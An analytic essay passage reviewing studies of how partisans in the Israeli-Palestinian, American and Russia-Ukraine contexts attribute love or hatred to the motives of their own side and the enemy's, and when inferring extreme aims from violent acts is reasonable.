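Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, found that people judge their own side's attacks differently from the enemy's, which they would not do if they simply inferred aims from effects. They asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. Participants rated love of one's own side and hatred of the other side as reasons, from 1 ("certainly no") to 4 ("certainly yes").

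| Whose support for violence | Who explained it | Love of their own side | Hatred of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israelis' | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis' | Palestinians | 2.77 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians' | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians' | Israelis | 2.23 | 3.27 |

Israelis and Palestinians both thought their own side was motivated more by love than hatred, and the other side more by hatred than love. They gave almost the same rating to Palestinians' hatred of Israelis, but differed over whether Palestinians also acted out of love for their own people. They disagreed more about Israelis' hatred than about Israelis' love. The comparison is rough, because the researchers interviewed Israelis by telephone and Palestinians in person, and in different languages.

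Another survey of 498 Israelis found that those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred were less willing to negotiate and less likely to say they would vote for a peace deal. The relationship was weak, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in willingness to negotiate. Waytz and colleagues write that the asymmetry increases such attitudes, but this survey can't establish causation, because people who already oppose a deal may find it convenient to believe that hatred motivates the other side.

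They also tried to change people's judgements. They asked 331 American Democrats and Republicans to rate the motives of both parties on a scale from 1 to 7, and promised some of them money for judging the other party accurately. Participants who were not offered money rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love for its own members at 3.89. Those who were offered money gave ratings of 4.35 and 4.70. They were also more optimistic about reaching agreement, but not significantly more willing to negotiate.

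The money brought people's judgements of the other party close to how participants described their own, with average ratings of 4.09 for hatred and 4.66 for love. People may have thought harder and changed their minds, or they may have guessed that the researchers would check their answers against what the other party's supporters said, and reported that side's view of itself without believing it. The gain in optimism suggests that at least some of the change was sincere.

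Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, replicated the basic finding with 635 American partisans and then with another 641, most of whom they questioned again three months later. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but did not judge their own party's any more kindly. If the same is true of armed conflicts, we would expect judgements to be harshest soon after an attack, which fits Abrahms's suggestion that they soften with time. But Hughes and Stewart did not try to change how threatened people felt, so harsh judgements may also have made people feel threatened.

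*Motivated causal judgments and responsibility for civilian casualties in military conflicts* reports two experiments in Poland that kept the act the same and changed who committed it. Poles held attackers more responsible for civilian deaths when the attackers were Russian than when they were Ukrainian. They did not hold attackers significantly less responsible for hitting a public building when defending soldiers had moved there, although Jones and Davis's theory suggests that people make allowances for circumstances. Poles strongly support Ukraine, which may have biased them. But they also knew how the real war began, and using that knowledge to judge an invented attack is not obviously irrational.

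People may share enough normative assumptions to agree about why a stranger shuts a door, but the experiments with Israelis, Palestinians, Americans and Poles suggest that they share fewer of these assumptions when they have taken a side.

### Actions that look like mistakes

None of these experiments varied how rational the attackers seemed, although a correspondent inference depends on it. If a group killed its hostages because a guard panicked, observers can learn little from the deaths about what the group's leaders want.

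Kenealy, Ollerenshaw and Lee, in *Observable Bounds of Rationality and Credibility in International Relations*, studied a related question about heads of government. In 2012 President Barack Obama warned Syria that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", but he did not attack when Syria used them the following year. The warning may have been a sensible gamble that happened to fail. But it was reportedly unscripted and followed a series of rushed meetings, so it may instead have been a mistake that a more experienced president would have avoided.

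Kenealy and colleagues expect observers to notice when a leader seems inexperienced or hurried. Such a leader may not have thought through the downsides of carrying out a threat, so the threat is a poor guide to what the leader will do. The researchers designed an experiment that randomly varies signs of a leader's ability and of how difficult the circumstances are. They expect ability to matter most when circumstances are difficult, just as a chess master's skill is a bigger advantage at chess than at noughts and crosses. A pilot study tentatively supported their expectations.

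This is close to what value learning requires, since observers consider the planner before drawing conclusions about the goal. However, Kenealy and colleagues ask whether people believe a leader's threat, not what they think the leader wants. Their method could be combined with Abrahms's by telling some participants that the group's leaders ordered the killings and others that a guard disobeyed orders. If both sets of participants rated the group's aims as equally extreme, they would be ignoring evidence of error. If the difference Abrahms found disappeared when participants were told the guard had disobeyed, they would be reasoning more carefully than Abrahms suggests.

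### Whether observers are right

Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to respond in a certain way, not an error. Comparing people's account of an enemy's motives with the enemy's own account measures agreement. If the accounts disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. People can also be wrong about their own motives, so the two accounts could agree and both be mistaken.

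We could instead try to find out how much love and hatred actually contribute. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* points out that joining a conflict usually both helps one's own group and harms the other, so the act fits both motives. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm separated the two motives with a game played by rival football fans and by supporters of rival political parties. Players could keep their money, put it in a fund that helped only their own group, or put it in one that helped their group and also took money from the other.

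Earlier studies had suggested that people mainly want to help their own side. Weisel and Böhm found that hatred could also play an important part, especially between bitter enemies and in conflicts about morality. Players showed more of it when they could withhold a benefit from the other group than when they had to take its money. So observers may well be right to see some hatred in their enemies, but in many cases they are probably wrong to see nothing else. However, the players had only small sums at stake, so the results are weak evidence about people who fire rockets.

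A stronger objection to Abrahms's theory is that inferring extreme aims from extreme acts may be reasonable. A group can announce a modest demand whatever it really wants. Tingley and Walter (2011) note that in most models of bargaining, threats and promises have little influence if a party loses nothing by making them. It is therefore sensible for an observer to give more weight to what a group does than to what it announces.

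Suppose that 20 per cent of armed groups want to destroy the state and the rest only want their prisoners back, but all of them announce the second aim. If 60 per cent of the first kind kill their hostages and 15 per cent of the second kind do, half of the groups that kill their hostages want to destroy the state. An observer who hears of a killing should raise the probability of the extreme aim from 20 to 50 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the groups with the modest aim kill their hostages, the figure is 75 per cent, and if they kill them as often as the others do, it stays at 20. (All these numbers are invented.)

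Abrahms's experiment shows that people revise their opinion of a group in the direction this reasoning supports. To show that they revise it too much, Abrahms would need to know how often groups with each kind of aim kill their hostages. Young thinks that groups with extreme tactics tend to have extreme demands, citing al-Qaida's wish for a global caliphate and Hamas's claim to all of historic Palestine. Abrahms's 2006 list is some evidence for this, since territorial aims, which are the easiest to satisfy, were rarer among groups that mainly attacked civilians.

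But the list is short, and it relies on the groups' own announcements, which are unreliable if the objection is right. The reasoning can also be circular. *Extremism and Terrorism* warns that many writers call a group extremist because it uses terrorism, which makes it true by definition that extremists use terrorism. To test the inference, researchers have to classify groups' aims without looking at their tactics.

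The inference can be reasonable on average and still be badly wrong about a particular group. Bin Laden's private papers suggest he wanted roughly what he had demanded, so Americans who thought he attacked them for their freedoms misunderstood him. Israel made the opposite mistake before October 2023, when it took Hamas's restraint as a sign that Hamas wanted calm.
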